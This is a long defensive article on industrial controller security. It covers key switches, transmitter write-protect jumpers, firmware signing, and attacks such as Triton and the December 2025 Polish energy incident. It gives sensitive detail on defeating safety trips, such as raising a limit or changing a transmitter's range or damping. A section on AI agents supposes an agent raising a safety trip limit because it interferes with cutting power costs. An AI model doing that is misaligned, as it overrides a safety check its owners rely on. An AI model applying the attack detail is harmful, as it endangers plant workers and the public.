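- Changing the program requires a computer with the maker's programming software, and the key at PROGRAM.

The plant handles setpoints in a similar way. With the key at RUN, the Tricon accepts changes only to defined variables, and only after someone has taken the function out of service with a separate hardware switch and the workstation has confirmed it. The controller then opens access with functions named "gate enable" and "gate disable". Despite their names, these are blocks of software, probably the kind Midnight Blue meant when it noted that a plant's own program can override the read-only state of RUN.

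The same upgrade at Diablo Canyon includes a second safety system, the Advanced Logic System, which comes much closer to what item 10 describes. It runs its logic in configurable circuits instead of as software on a processor. A workstation can adjust its settings only when someone has physically connected a data link and a hardwired switch is active. Even then, the workstation cannot change the safety logic over that link, because doing so requires special tools and removing a circuit board. Separate transmit-only links send out readings, so the plant can block incoming messages and still monitor the system.

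The NRC's approval is weak evidence that a firmware-enforced key is enough alone. The staff accepted the key as one of several measures, at a plant where each workstation could reach only one division. Their 2012 general evaluation also left out the cybersecurity elements of the regulatory guide it applied. At Petro Rabigh, less than eight months after the Diablo Canyon decision, the measures around the key had already failed.

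### Code that waits for the key to turn

A Tricon's main processors connect to the plant network through a plug-in card, the communication module, which has its own operating system and firmware. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* describes two flaws in that module, both with 2020 identifiers, that an attacker could exploit while the key is at RUN.

The less serious flaw lets an attacker put the module into a fault state. The safety program may keep running, but outside systems can no longer reach the controller through that module, and a careful engineer might well shut the process down.

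The more serious flaw gives an attacker full control of the module's operating system and lets them replace its firmware. The procedure Invensys described to the NRC for updating a module's firmware requires turning the key to STOP, removing the module from the controller and using a separate tool. The flaw lets an attacker bypass all three steps over the network.

The key does not affect either attack, because the Tricon checks the key in its main processors and neither attack needs to send them anything. Malicious code in the module cannot immediately load a new safety program, since the main processors would still reject it. But Dragos points out that the code could stay in the module and monitor the main processors until someone turns the key.

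Suppose the tank's safety controller is a Tricon with such code in its communication module. The key stays at RUN for eight months and nothing happens. Then an authorised engineer turns it to PROGRAM to load a revised trip. The code detects the change and loads a malicious program. An hour later, the engineer turns the key back to RUN and removes it, as Schneider advises, but the malicious program is already on the controller even though the plant followed every rule about the key.

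The engineer might not find the added program either. The module carries everything the workstation reads from the controller, so code in the module could hide the program from the programming software as well as from operators' screens and historians.

Dragos writes that the waiting code could act when the key moves to REMOTE or PROGRAM. ICS-CERT and the NRC say that a Tricon accepts program changes only when the key is at PROGRAM, so with the key at REMOTE, the code could probably change parameters but not load a new program.

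Dragos describes this as a possible attack and does not report that anyone has carried it out. Schneider had already fixed the flaws before Dragos reported them but had not documented them, so owners of older modules had no particular reason to update quickly. Schneider later published an advisory. Dragos expects similar problems in other makers' safety controllers with add-on network modules. It recommends firewalls that block access to every undocumented service on the module, even from the engineering workstation.

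The case shows that the protection a hardwired switch gives depends heavily on its place in the circuit. A gate between the network and the communication module would keep the attack out of the module while the switch was blocking. If the gate were instead between the module and the main processors, code could enter the module and remain there until the switch stopped blocking, as it could with the Tricon's own key.

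### PLC2Shell

The newest example concerns ordinary controllers. CODESYS sells a runtime, the software that executes the control program on a controller, and many manufacturers build it into their firmware. The company says that about 1,000 device types from more than 500 manufacturers use the runtime, and that well over ten million compatible controllers are in service.

*PLC2Shell* (2026), by the Austrian security company Limes Security, describes about 40 vulnerabilities in CODESYS products. CERT@VDE, which coordinates the disclosure of industrial vulnerabilities, published the first eleven on 24 and 30 November 2026. The worst of them, scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, lets an attacker run any code on the controller without logging in. Limes Security demonstrated code execution on Windows, Linux and VxWorks versions of the CODESYS runtime and on a Schneider Electric Modicon M241, a common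 small controller.

Limes Security's overview of the flaws does not mention mode switches, so it is unclear whether a switch at RUN would block the attack. The answer could differ between manufacturers, since each decides how its switch works. Because the attack needs no login, the faulty code must run before the controller has established who the sender is. It may well also run before any check of the switch, in which case the switch would not block the attack.

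Once the attacker's code is running, it controls the runtime, the software that executes the program and drives the outputs, so a check inside that software cannot stop it. Limes Security warns that an attacker could alter setpoints and outputs while operators' screens keep showing plausible values. A switch would help at that stage only if something outside the runtime enforced it.

Limes Security also made its access to the devices in its laboratory survive a restart and last until someone reinstalled the firmware, whereas the Triton implant disappeared on a full reset.

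Fixes for the Windows-based runtimes were available by 2 December 2026, and CODESYS planned to release the Linux update later that month. Owners of dedicated controllers have to wait for the manufacturer to pass the fix on. The same runtime also runs on ordinary industrial PCs, Raspberry Pis and virtual machines, so some installations have no manufacturer's key switch to rely on in the meantime.

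An AND gate on the network line would block this attack even if nobody knew about the flaw in advance. That matters more if AI makes firmware flaws easier to find. But many of these controllers exchange readings and setpoints over the same line all day, so their owners could not cut it without stopping the plant.

### What a hardwired switch cannot do

A hardwired switch gives no protection while it is set to let changes through (a closed circuit), because the gate then copies every bit to the controller, whoever sent it. A plant that leaves the switch in that position for a year is no better protected than one that leaves a Tricon at PROGRAM.

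Setting the switch back to block also does not remove anything that has already got in. It can cut an implant off from its operators if it covers every line that could carry their messages, which a firmware-enforced key cannot do. But an implant that already has its instructions could still act with the data line dead, for example by raising the tank's trip point on a chosen date.

A controller may even be compromised before the plant owns it. Limes Security notes that malicious code which persists on a device can travel with spare parts, through maintenance providers, or inside machines delivered with a built-in controller. A hardwired switch that blocked changes from the first day onward would not remove code that was already there.

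The switch can also make it harder to check whether the program on the controller has been changed. An engineer needs a connection to the controller to compare its program with the approved copy, and under item 10, plants disconnect monitoring equipment as well as maintenance equipment. If the hardwired switch blocks that connection, somebody has to turn the key to make the check, and any code waiting for the key to turn could then change the program.

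## Which changes still get through when the switch is set to RUN?

A mode switch that works as intended can still let a harmful change through, because it blocks only certain operations. On a Rockwell controller set to RUN, nobody can change the program over the network, but other devices can still change the numbers the program uses. A Triconex Tricon set to RUN normally blocks those changes too. On some newer controllers, RUN doesn't lock anything, so passwords have to provide the protection instead.

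### What RUN refuses on five controllers

The first table shows what five controllers accept over the network while set to RUN. One row covers forced inputs and outputs, which are values that an engineer overrides from the programming software, usually for a test. If someone forces the tank's level input to 50%, the program uses 50% no matter how full the tank is.

The Tricon column draws mainly on the maker's manual, which Dragos' *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* (2021) quotes at length. The S7-300 column covers the older models with a key described in Siemens' *PLC S7-300, CPU Specifications CPU 312 IFM to CPU 318-2 DP*, and the S7-1500 column follows Siemens' *SIMATIC S7-1500/ET 200MP Automation system* (2023). Schneider Electric's *Commanding State Transitions* describes the Schneider controller, which engineers program with the company's SoMachine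 software.

| Operation at RUN | Tricon | Rockwell Logix | Siemens S7-300 with key | Siemens S7-1500 | Schneider (SoMachine) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program download | no | no | with password | with full access | not stated |
| Online edit | no | no | with password | with full access | yes |
| Mode change by software | no | no | not stated | with read access | yes |
| Data write | no, unless the program allows it | yes | yes | with operator-panel access | yes |
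| Forced input or output | not stated | not stated | not stated | with full access | not stated |
| Firmware update | not stated | no | not stated | with full access | not stated |

"Not stated" means the maker's description of the switch does not mention the operation. The operation may still get through in RUN, and the safest way to find out is to try it on a spare controller.

An intruder who has stolen the password can change the program on an S7-300 set to RUN without touching the key. The key's positions are RUN-P, RUN, STOP and MRES, which resets the memory. RUN-P runs the program and leaves it open to changes, while at RUN a change needs a password. The key can be removed at RUN and STOP but not at RUN-P, so an engineer carrying the key at least knows that nobody left the controller at RUN-P.

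The protection also depends on how the engineers configured the controller. Siemens' *Setting options for the level of protection* (2024), which covers the S7-300 and S7-400, describes a default level that gives no protection. The control program can use the PROTECT instruction to block changes while the controller runs, and a password can lift the block if the engineers chose that option.

RUN does almost the opposite on the Schneider controller, whose Run/Stop input must be at RUN before start commands from the programming software or an operator's panel take effect. An engineer can also load a partial change into the running controller without stopping it. The panel sends its start command through two system variables, so writing data to this controller can also change its mode.

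### Why "RUN or REMOTE" is good advice for one make and bad for another

After the Triton attack, Dragos advised owners of Triconex controllers to keep the key at RUN or REMOTE. That makes sense for a Tricon, which blocks program downloads in both positions. On a Rockwell controller, following the same advice would leave the program open to changes.

| Operation | Tricon at REMOTE | Tricon at PROGRAM | Rockwell at REMOTE | Rockwell at PROGRAM |
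| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program download | no | yes | yes, once software has changed the mode | yes |
| Online edit | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Mode change by software | not stated | yes | yes | no |
| Data write | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Firmware update | not stated | not stated | yes | yes |

On a Tricon, "remote" refers to changing values from a distance, whereas Rockwell Automation's glossary describes REMOTE as the position in which a remote client can control the controller's mode.

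Suppose a plant uses a Rockwell controller to run the tank's pump and a Tricon to provide the high-level trip. A supervisor reads the Triconex advice and sets both keys to REMOTE. The Tricon still rejects a new program, but the Rockwell controller now accepts an online edit while the pump is running. The tank may show no sign of the edit until the new rule causes unexpected behavior. Dragos calls REMOTE the most vulnerable state on a Rockwell controller because someone could disrupt a live process without any notice.

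If a technician turns a Rockwell controller's key from PROGRAM to REMOTE after loading a program, the controller stays in programming mode and the program does not start. The technician has to turn the key to RUN and then back to REMOTE, or start the program from the software. Someone who learned on another make might reasonably conclude that the key is normally left in REMOTE.

REMOTE also carries a risk on the Tricon, because the variables it lets outside devices change may include the level at which the pump trips. The Dragos advice protects against the malware it was aimed at, which had to load a program, but not against someone who only wants to change the value of a variable.

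RUN is therefore the better setting for both makes, and the FBI and its partner agencies advise it for any controller with a physical mode switch.

### Controllers without a key

The Siemens S7-1200, a common small controller and one of the models intruders targeted in the United States in 2026, has no physical mode switch. Engineers start and stop it from the programming software. For controllers whose mode is switched in software, the FBI recommends turning on programming protection in Siemens' software to limit who can change the program remotely.

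The larger S7-1500 can have buttons marked RUN and STOP, but they do not lock the program. On the model in Siemens' *CPU 1515-2 PN (6ES7515-2AN03-0AB0)* (2022), they set whether the controller is allowed to run. An engineer with the right account can load new program blocks while it is running.

Passwords and user accounts decide what an S7-1500 refuses. Siemens defines several levels of access:

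- With full access, a user can change the program and the hardware configuration.
- With read access, a user can look at the program but not change it, and operators' panels still work.
- With operator-panel access (Siemens calls it HMI access, for human-machine interface), a user can do only what a panel needs.
- With no access, even operators' panels cannot connect.

Despite its name, "read" access apparently lets someone stop the controller. Siemens lists switching between RUN and STOP among the actions that operator-panel access rules out, but not among those that read access rules out.

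Siemens ships the S7-1500 with the strictest level as the default, which is better than the S7-300's default of no protection. From firmware version 3.1, engineers give these rights to named users instead of setting one password per level. That makes it easier to limit what each person can do, but the lock is still something a remote party can open:

- At least one user must have full access, or the programming software will not compile the configuration. There is always an account worth stealing.
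- Engineers can load changes to user accounts while the controller runs, so giving someone new rights need not interrupt the process.
- The time limit that engineers can set for users does not apply to connections from the programming software. A session that someone forgets to close stays open, much like a key that someone forgets to turn back.
- Engineers can switch access control off altogether, which gives every user nearly full access. Siemens marks this option with its most serious safety warning and advises using it only in a protected environment, such as during commissioning.

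The S7-1500 also has a front display where someone at the cabinet can set additional password protection, which is probably its closest equivalent to a key.

Some owners could add their own key switch. On S7-1500 controllers that use passwords for access levels, an instruction in the control program can disable those passwords. An engineer can wire an ordinary key switch to one of the controller's inputs and write a few lines of code that disable the passwords while the key is at "locked". A stolen password then doesn't work until someone turns the key. However, the instruction doesn't affect the rights of named users in newer firmware, so an upgrade could leave the key with no effect. Because software enforces this arrangement, it also has the weaknesses of any firmware-enforced switch.

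### Why a controller at RUN has to accept data writes

Ordinary controllers receive new values all day. An operator may lower the pump's stop value for the afternoon if the liquid in the tank starts to foam, or a controller further down the line may send a message that it is about to draw more liquid. According to Rockwell Automation, a controller at RUN can answer such messages and share named values, called tags, with other controllers.

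If RUN blocked all of this, the operator would have to fetch the key for every new setpoint. Somebody would probably leave the key at REMOTE, and the program would lose its protection as well. Because RUN lets data through, owners can use it during normal operation.

Siemens makes a similar choice on the S7-1500, which uses an access level rather than a key. The access level does not restrict communication between controllers, except at the strictest level. There, the controller turns off a service that lets other devices read and write its memory directly.

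A safety controller can be stricter because its limits seldom change, so a Tricon can block outside writes at RUN and still do its work. But its control program can also allow outside writes while the key is at RUN, as at Diablo Canyon. How much a Tricon blocks therefore depends partly on how often its program allows these writes, and for how long.

### A tank that trips at 90%

Return to the five-metre tank. The high-level trip cuts power to the pump at 4.5 metres, which is 90% of the tank's height. The rule in the program is

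if level ≥ limit, cut power to the pump

and the engineers have kept the limit as a value in the controller's memory, so that they can adjust it without loading a new program. It is 90. Someone on the network now writes 99.

| | Limit at 90% | Limit at 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level at which the pump trips | 4.5 m | 4.95 m |
| Room left in the tank | 50 cm | 5 cm |
| Time until overflow, if the level rises 5 cm a minute | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
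| Result if the pipe drains another 10 cm into the tank after the trip | level stops at 4.6 m | tank overflows |

The trip still exists and would pass a quick inspection, but it now works only if everything else is nearly perfect. If the transmitter reads two percentage points low, a full tank reads 98% and the pump never trips. With the limit at 90%, the same faulty transmitter would have tripped the pump when the tank was 92% full, 40 centimetres below the top.

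The switch has worked as its maker promised. Nobody has changed the program, so an engineer who compares its instructions with the approved copy finds no difference. An alarm on the key does not sound, because the key has not moved.

Whether a write to a limit succeeds depends on the controller. A Tricon set to RUN blocks the write unless its program allows outside writes. A Tricon set to REMOTE accepts it, although that key position would still have blocked Triton's first program. A Rockwell controller set to RUN accepts the write if engineers have left the limit writable.

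### Constants, read-only values and caps

The simplest remedy is to write the number into the rule:

if level ≥ 90, cut power to the pump

The switch leaves data open to change, so a limit stored as data can still be overwritten. If the limit is instead a constant in the program, changing it from 90 to 99 means changing the program, which a Tricon or Rockwell controller blocks when the switch is set to RUN.

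Alternatively, engineers can keep the limit as a named value but make it read-only for outside devices. Operators can still see it on their screens, which a bare constant may not allow. The protection works only if the controller itself enforces it. If the operator's screen only hides the button for changing the limit, another computer can still write a new value directly to the controller.

Some limits do need to change from time to time. For those, the program can accept a written value but cap it:

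limit in use = the smaller of the written value and 90

If someone writes a trip limit of 99%, the controller uses 90%. If someone writes 85% because the tank is foaming, it accepts that value. Operators can lower the limit to make the trip more cautious, but they can't raise it above 90%. A minimum is useful too, since a limit of 10% would trip the pump almost at once and stop production. Both bounds have to be constants, or an intruder could change them first.

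With these remedies, an engineer has to turn the key and load a new program whenever the plant needs a different constant, and the controller is open to other changes in the meantime. They are worth using for a trip limit that changes once a year, but not for a setpoint that changes every hour.

A constant also does not help if someone forces the level input. The S7-300 reads its inputs, replaces the forced ones with the values the engineer chose, and then runs the program. If the tank is at 95% and the forced value is 50%, the program leaves the pump running because 50 is below the constant, 90.

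Most models in Siemens' older manual can force up to ten inputs and outputs, and the largest can force up to 256 values. A yellow light on the front shows that a force is active, but only to someone at the cabinet. Neither this manual nor Rockwell Automation's list of modes lists forcing among the things RUN prevents. On the S7-1500, by contrast, the test functions that write values need full access.

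### False values on the operator's screen

The switch does not protect what operators see. An operator's screen belongs to a separate computer, which repeatedly reads the level from the controller and displays it. Someone who controls that computer, or the network between it and the controller, can replace the number before it reaches the screen. The controller's program and data remain correct, so there is no change for the switch to block.

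A false reading is dangerous because operators act on it. Suppose the tank is at 4.4 metres but the screen shows 3.1. The operator thinks the tank is running low, raises the pump's stop value and perhaps starts the pump by hand. Neither a password nor a key at RUN would block these commands, because they are legitimate and come from an authorised person. The intruder has caused a harmful change through the operator, without sending the controller anything.

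A false screen can also hide an earlier change. If the trip limit is 99% in the controller but the screen shows 90%, an operator who checks the screen every morning will find nothing wrong. The FBI reported altered displays in the 2026 attacks on US controllers, along with program changes that disabled alarms and shutdowns.

False readings alone should not make the tank overflow, because the safety controller does not rely on the operator's screen. An intruder would also have to defeat the safety controller's trip, for example by raising its limit. Operators also need a way to check the level without relying on the same computer, such as a gauge on the side of the tank.

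### An AI agent that may only adjust setpoints

Suppose an owner gives an AI agent permission to change setpoints and keeps the key at RUN. On a Rockwell controller, this stops the agent, or anyone who takes over its account, from changing the program. But the key doesn't limit how the agent uses its permission to change setpoints, because those changes are data writes, which RUN allows.

Suppose the agent's task is to cut the electricity bill. Power is cheap at night, so the agent tries to store more liquid then by raising the pump's stop value from four metres to 4.6. That is above the high-level trip, so the safety controller cuts power to the pump every night. If the agent can also write to the trip limit, raising it to 99% would stop the interruptions. This requires neither malice nor a fault in the controller. The agent may see the trip limit as a number much like the stop value, and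 raise it because it interferes with the task.

"Setpoints only" is therefore too vague a permission. The owner has to decide which values the agent may write and how far it may move each one, and the controller has to enforce those limits. For the tank, the program could cap the stop value at 4.2 metres. A request for 4.6 metres would then set it to 4.2 metres, whether the request came from the agent, a tired operator or an attacker's AI-generated script.

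On an S7-1500, giving the agent an account with operator-panel access would keep it from loading programs. But that access may cover many values, so the engineers still have to make the dangerous ones read-only. On the Schneider controller, the dangerous values include the two system variables that can start it.

An agent can be misled in the same way as an operator. If it takes its readings from the computer that feeds the screens, and that computer reports 3.1 metres when the tank is at 4.4, the agent will keep filling, possibly faster than a person would, and it cannot walk over to check the gauge. The high-level trip should therefore be in a separate safety controller with its own transmitter, its key at RUN and its limit written as a constant. The agent should have no account on that controller.

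## How well do write-protect jumpers and firmware locks hold?

Even with its key at RUN and its limit written as a constant, a safety controller trips only if its transmitter reports a high level. Physical write-protect switches on transmitters have done well in the few published tests, but testers got past every software lock. Firmware locks also have a worse record than the physical switches. In December 2025, attackers loaded broken firmware onto controllers at Polish wind and solar farms, where the check that should have rejected it was either missing or switched off.

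### Commands on the signal wires

The two wires that carry a transmitter's 4–20 mA current can also carry digital messages. The HART protocol adds these messages to the current as a small, fast ripple that averages to zero, so the level reading stays the same. A technician can therefore read or change the transmitter's settings without laying another cable.

Each HART message contains the instrument's address, a command number, any data and a one-byte checksum. The checksum catches errors caused by electrical noise, but anyone who alters a message can easily recompute it. LOGIIC, a partnership between oil and gas companies and the US Department of Homeland Security, reported in 2021 that HART versions 5 and 7 have no built-in encryption or proof of the sender's identity. All nine safety instruments it tested treated every command as legitimate, whoever had sent it.

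A technician can send commands from a handheld communicator. Many plants also run instrument-management software on an ordinary Windows computer, which reaches the instruments through the safety controller or through a multiplexer, a box that forwards messages without checking them. Anyone who controls that computer can reconfigure a transmitter from the office, and an AI agent with access to the software could do the same.

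### What a changed range or damping value does

Doubling the transmitter's range, as in the earlier example, would halve the level it reports, and someone would probably notice. But a much smaller change is enough to disable the trip.

On the Rosemount transmitter, engineers choose which pressures correspond to 4 and 20 mA. Five metres of water produces about 49 kilopascals (kPa) at the foot of the tank, so the 20 mA point should be 49 kPa. Suppose someone changes it to 55 kPa, the pressure under 5.6 metres of water. The safety controller still trips at 18.4 mA, but a brim-full tank now produces only

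current = 4 + 16 × (5 ÷ 5.6) = 18.3 mA

and the pump keeps running. The table compares several settings.

| Pressure at 20 mA | Top of range | Reading when the level is 4 m | True level at which the pump trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49 kPa (correct) | 5.0 m | 4.00 m | 4.50 m |
| 52 kPa | 5.3 m | 3.77 m | 4.77 m |
| 55 kPa | 5.6 m | 3.57 m | never (5.04 m is above the rim) |
| 98 kPa | 10 m | 2.00 m | never |

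Setting the top of the range anywhere above 5.56 metres disables the trip. The ordinary controller has its own transmitter, so the two readings would differ, but this would expose the change only if the plant has a mismatch alarm or someone regularly compares them. Reversing the range would make a filling tank look like an emptying one. Industrial Cyber's *Intelligent Field Device (IFD) security* lists reversal among the ways to keep a safety function from acting.

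Damping smooths a jumpy reading by making the transmitter respond more slowly. Emerson allows damping of 0 to 60 seconds. On the tank, where the level rises 5 cm a minute, even the longest setting would delay the trip by no more than a minute, letting the level rise by at most another 5 cm.

A faster process is less forgiving. Suppose a vessel normally runs at 10 bar, trips at 12 bar and may burst at 15. A blocked outlet makes the pressure rise by 0.1 bar a second. If the damping acts as a first-order lag, which is the usual model, the reading falls behind the true pressure by

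lag = rate of rise × damping × (1 − e^(−t ÷ damping))

where t is the time since the rise began. With no damping, the trip comes after 20 seconds. With 60 seconds of damping, the reading reaches 12 bar after about 57 seconds, when the true pressure is already 15.7 bar.

Raising the damping is also a common way to reduce noise in a signal, so an AI agent told to reduce false alarms might well do it without any attacker involved.

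The write-protect switch blocks both changes, because range and damping are configuration settings. Makers differ on what else their switches cover. On one Honeywell level transmitter, the jumper also blocks calibration changes and disables password access, according to the *SLG 700 SmartLine Level Transmitter User's Manual*.

### Testing the jumpers

Tinnel and Cochrane's *Getting to the HART of the Matter* (2021) describes how the LOGIIC testers built four safety systems from different makers' products and attacked them. The testers assumed that an attacker already controlled the instrument-management computer. They ran each attack with no protection in place, then repeated it with each available protection that might stop it.

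| Protection | Number tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical jumper or switch on the instrument | 3 instruments | held on all three, apart from a few maintenance commands |
| Software lock, or a mix of software and hardware | 6 instruments | testers bypassed all six |
| Safety controller blocks standard write commands | 4 controllers | testers bypassed one |
| Safety controller blocks maker-specific commands | 3 controllers | testers bypassed one; all three also blocked status readings |

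One instrument had separate hardware and software locks and appears in both of the first two rows. Another had no lock at all.

The software locks had common weaknesses. Passcodes had four to eight characters, sometimes only digits, and no instrument locked anyone out after wrong guesses. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so a program making one guess a second would try them all in under three hours. Often an intruder would not need to guess, because the codes crossed the network unencrypted unless the owner had turned encryption on. With the code, an intruder could set a new one and lock the owner out.

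Blocking commands at the safety controller ranked second to the jumper, but Tinnel and Cochrane write that owners often don't use it. Under HART, the controller cannot distinguish manufacturer-specific commands that read values from those that write them, so blocking these commands also removes information from operators' screens.

The testers tried only three jumpers and only some of the commands that each instrument accepts, and they ran out of time to write malicious firmware. Their results don't establish whether a circuit or the instrument's own firmware enforces the protection, and Emerson doesn't specify this for the Rosemount either. If firmware enforces it, altered firmware could ignore it, as on the Tricon. The testers put at least one unprotected instrument into firmware-upgrade mode over HART, so a jumper is most useful if someone sets it before an intruder gains access.

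### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511 is the main safety standard for process plants such as refineries. Its current edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), requires smart sensors to be "write-protected to prevent inadvertent modification", unless a safety review allows them to stay writable. The review can cover human factors such as people not following procedures.

The earlier edition, IEC (2003), covered only modification "from a remote location". The later edition dropped those words, so its rule also covers accidental changes a technician makes at the instrument.

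The rule is weaker than it looks. "Inadvertent" refers to accidents, and the clause doesn't require a physical switch, so a four-digit passcode could satisfy it. The clause also covers sensors but not the valves that act on their readings. LOGIIC describes the standard as requiring write protection on all devices in a safety system, which goes beyond the clause. LOGIIC gives stricter and better advice, recommending that the hardware switch be used on every device that has one and opened only for maintenance.

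The standard also mentions AI, though not in connection with sensors. An owner who relies on a general-purpose controller's past record to justify using it for safety at the second of the standard's four integrity levels must show that the controller does not use AI. That rule concerns what runs inside the controller, so an AI system could still propose or send a transmitter's settings.

### How many jumpers are set?

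Nobody seems to have published how many jumpers are set in working plants. Only a third of the instruments in LOGIIC's sample had a physical switch, and Tinnel and Cochrane warn that this share may not represent the whole market.

Where an instrument does have a jumper, someone has to remember to set it. Honeywell's *Quick Start Installation Guide* (2015), for a transmitter that measures several quantities, lists "unprotected" as the default. Emerson's *Rosemount 3051N Smart Pressure Transmitter for nuclear service* states that a missing jumper leaves write protection off.

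The closest thing to a field audit is a report, covered in Industrial Cyber's *Deployment of smart instruments, process sensors not cyber secure in industrial environments*, that more than 3,000 smart instruments at one petrochemical site had no passwords. Some of those instruments may have had their jumpers set, but a site that never set a password on any of them probably paid little attention to jumpers either.

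Office records may not show whether an instrument is locked. UL's *How secure are your smart field instruments* points out that technicians change settings with handheld communicators, and that the plant's central systems often have no proper log of the change. Some Rosemount displays can show the security status, so an owner can check it there without opening the cover. For one of its temperature transmitters, WIKA tells owners to send a write command and confirm that the instrument rejects it. This is the better check because it tests both whether the lock is set and whether it works.

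### Three ways to protect firmware

Controllers and instruments keep their firmware in permanent memory. Anyone who can replace the firmware can also replace the code that enforces every firmware lock on the device. Makers have three common ways to prevent this.

| Protection | What enforces it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write-protect pin on the memory chip | a circuit, if a jumper sets the pin | changes to code in working memory |
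| Removable memory card | physical absence, if someone takes the card out | changes while the card is in the device |
| Signed updates | software on the device | flaws in the check, and attacks that don't use an update |

On some memory chips, a voltage on the write-protect pin, an electrical contact on the chip, blocks all writing. On many others, the pin only freezes a setting that lists which parts of the memory are locked. If the maker never filled in that list, the pin protects nothing. If software controls the voltage, malicious software may be able to change it.

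If the device can run without its memory card, the owner can load the firmware, then remove the card and store it. Write-protecting a card that stays in the device is less certain. The sliding tab on an ordinary SD card works only if the equipment that holds the card checks the tab's position, because the tab does not disconnect anything inside the card.

To sign an update, the maker calculates a short fingerprint of the firmware file and signs it with a secret key. The device calculates the fingerprint again and uses the matching public key to check the signature. Changing a single byte of the file changes the fingerprint, so the device should reject the altered file. This lets owners update devices remotely, but the check is software and can have bugs.

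None of the three would have stopped the Triton implant, which didn't arrive as an update or alter permanent memory.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms in Poland, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The fullest account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams.

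Each farm connects to the grid through a substation with a remote terminal unit (RTU), a controller that lets the grid operator monitor and control the site from a distance. Most of the farms had Hitachi RTUs that still had their factory passwords. The attackers got in through internet-facing firewalls, logged in to the RTUs with an account named "Default", and uploaded firmware corrupted with 240 bytes of filler where the program starts. The processor failed on the first instruction and restarted, in an endless loop.

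The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, though losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

A working signature check would have rejected the corrupted file. The RTUs lacked one for several reasons:

- Hitachi introduced the check in firmware version 13.2.1, and three of the four versions in use at the farms were older than that.
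- On the newer RTUs, the owner had to turn the check on, and nobody had.
- Even with the check on, a known flaw would have let an attacker bypass it. Hitachi fixed the flaw in version 13.7.7, which was newer than anything at the farms.

CERT Polska's list of versions shows that many of the RTUs could not have used the check without an update, although Semiconductor Engineering's *Learnings From The Polish Energy Sector Attacks* gives the impression that all of them could.

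Hitachi Energy blamed "insufficient cyber-hygiene within the broader system environment", SecurityWeek reported, and pointed to the default passwords and old firmware. That explanation is fair but incomplete. Hitachi had also shipped the check switched off, and even if an owner had turned it on, it would still have been vulnerable until version 13.7.7.

The attackers also disabled devices without installing firmware. They logged in to RTUs from another maker, Mikronika, with default passwords and ran a command to delete every file. In two cases they deleted essential files from protective relays, the devices that detect and isolate electrical faults, which left the relays unable to restart. Signature checks on updates do not prevent deletion. Write-protected memory would have helped if it covered those files, although a device also needs writable space for its logs and settings.

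On the same day, attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) relays the plant staff's account that someone had put Siemens controllers into STOP and set a password that kept the staff from restarting or reprogramming them. The staff restored the factory settings, which also erased the controllers' logs, and reloaded the programs from backups. Customers did not lose heat.

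That password worked as a lock, but it helped the intruder instead of the owner. A remote intruder who gets into a device first can use a software lock against its owner, but cannot do the same with a jumper.

The attackers had entered the smaller plant through another controller, made by WAGO, and damaged its storage before they left. The controller could no longer start, even after a factory reset.

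### What a locked device costs

Substations like the Polish ones normally have no staff, and their owners manage them remotely. If a jumper protected the firmware at all 30 farms, a technician would have to visit every site to install an update. At two sites a day, one team would need 15 working days. Installing the fix for Hitachi's signature check would have required these visits.

The delay matters most when attackers are already using the flaw that the update fixes. A jumper makes some flaws less urgent, because an attacker who bypasses the signature check still cannot write to the protected memory. But it does not stop an attacker from using a flaw to run code in working memory, and the last farm on the list would stay exposed to such a flaw for three weeks.

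Unlocked firmware can also lead to site visits at a time the attackers choose. An RTU stuck in a restart loop probably needs someone on site to repair or replace it, and the Polish attack came in snowy weather, two days before New Year's Eve. US agencies concluded from the attack that owners should plan for inoperative devices, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

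The switch adds less work for safety transmitters. The full version of Emerson's proof test includes a two-point calibration with pressure equipment, so a technician is normally at the instrument and can move the switch during the same visit. Changes between tests require a separate trip. If the process starts to use a denser liquid, for example, somebody has to go out and unlock the switch just to change the transmitter's range. A plant that does this every few weeks has a strong incentive to leave the switch unlocked.

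## Why are switches left open, and what did that allow in 2026?

Plants leave controller keys at REMOTE or PROGRAM, and transmitters unlocked, largely because locking a device again takes another trip to it, and so does unlocking it for the next change. In 2026, intruders whom US agencies link to Iran reached American controllers over the internet, changed their programs and disabled shutdown and alarm logic. A key at RUN should have blocked those program changes on at least one of the models they attacked, but it would not have blocked everything they did. The agencies have not published the switch position at any victim's site.

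### The walk to the cabinet

Mustard and Ayala (2024) write in *Security Resides in PLC Run Mode*, a column in a maintenance magazine, that the key is "routinely left in the Program or Remote position" because that suits the maintenance team. An engineer who follows the rules has to walk to the controller, turn the key, and walk back to the workstation to make the change. The engineer then has to return to the controller, turn the key back to RUN, and remove it.

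At Petro Rabigh the keys were a ten-minute walk from the control room. If the workstation is that far away, a two-minute edit requires 40 minutes of walking, to the key and back before the edit and again after it. An engineer tuning a new pump program might make ten edits in a week, which would mean almost seven hours of walking. Most people would leave the key at REMOTE until the job was finished, and some would then forget to turn it back.

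The trip to the switch is longer at sites with no staff. A water utility may have wells, towers and pump stations all over a district, with a cellular modem at each so that nobody has to drive out. An engineer in the office can stop, reprogram and restart a controller if its key is at REMOTE, but has to visit the site for each of those jobs if the key is at RUN.

But a Rockwell controller in RUN still sends readings and accepts setpoints, so the utility loses only the ability to change the program or the mode remotely. At a pump station that has worked the same way for years, it may need to do that only once or twice a year, so REMOTE is probably unnecessary at many of the sites that seem to need it.

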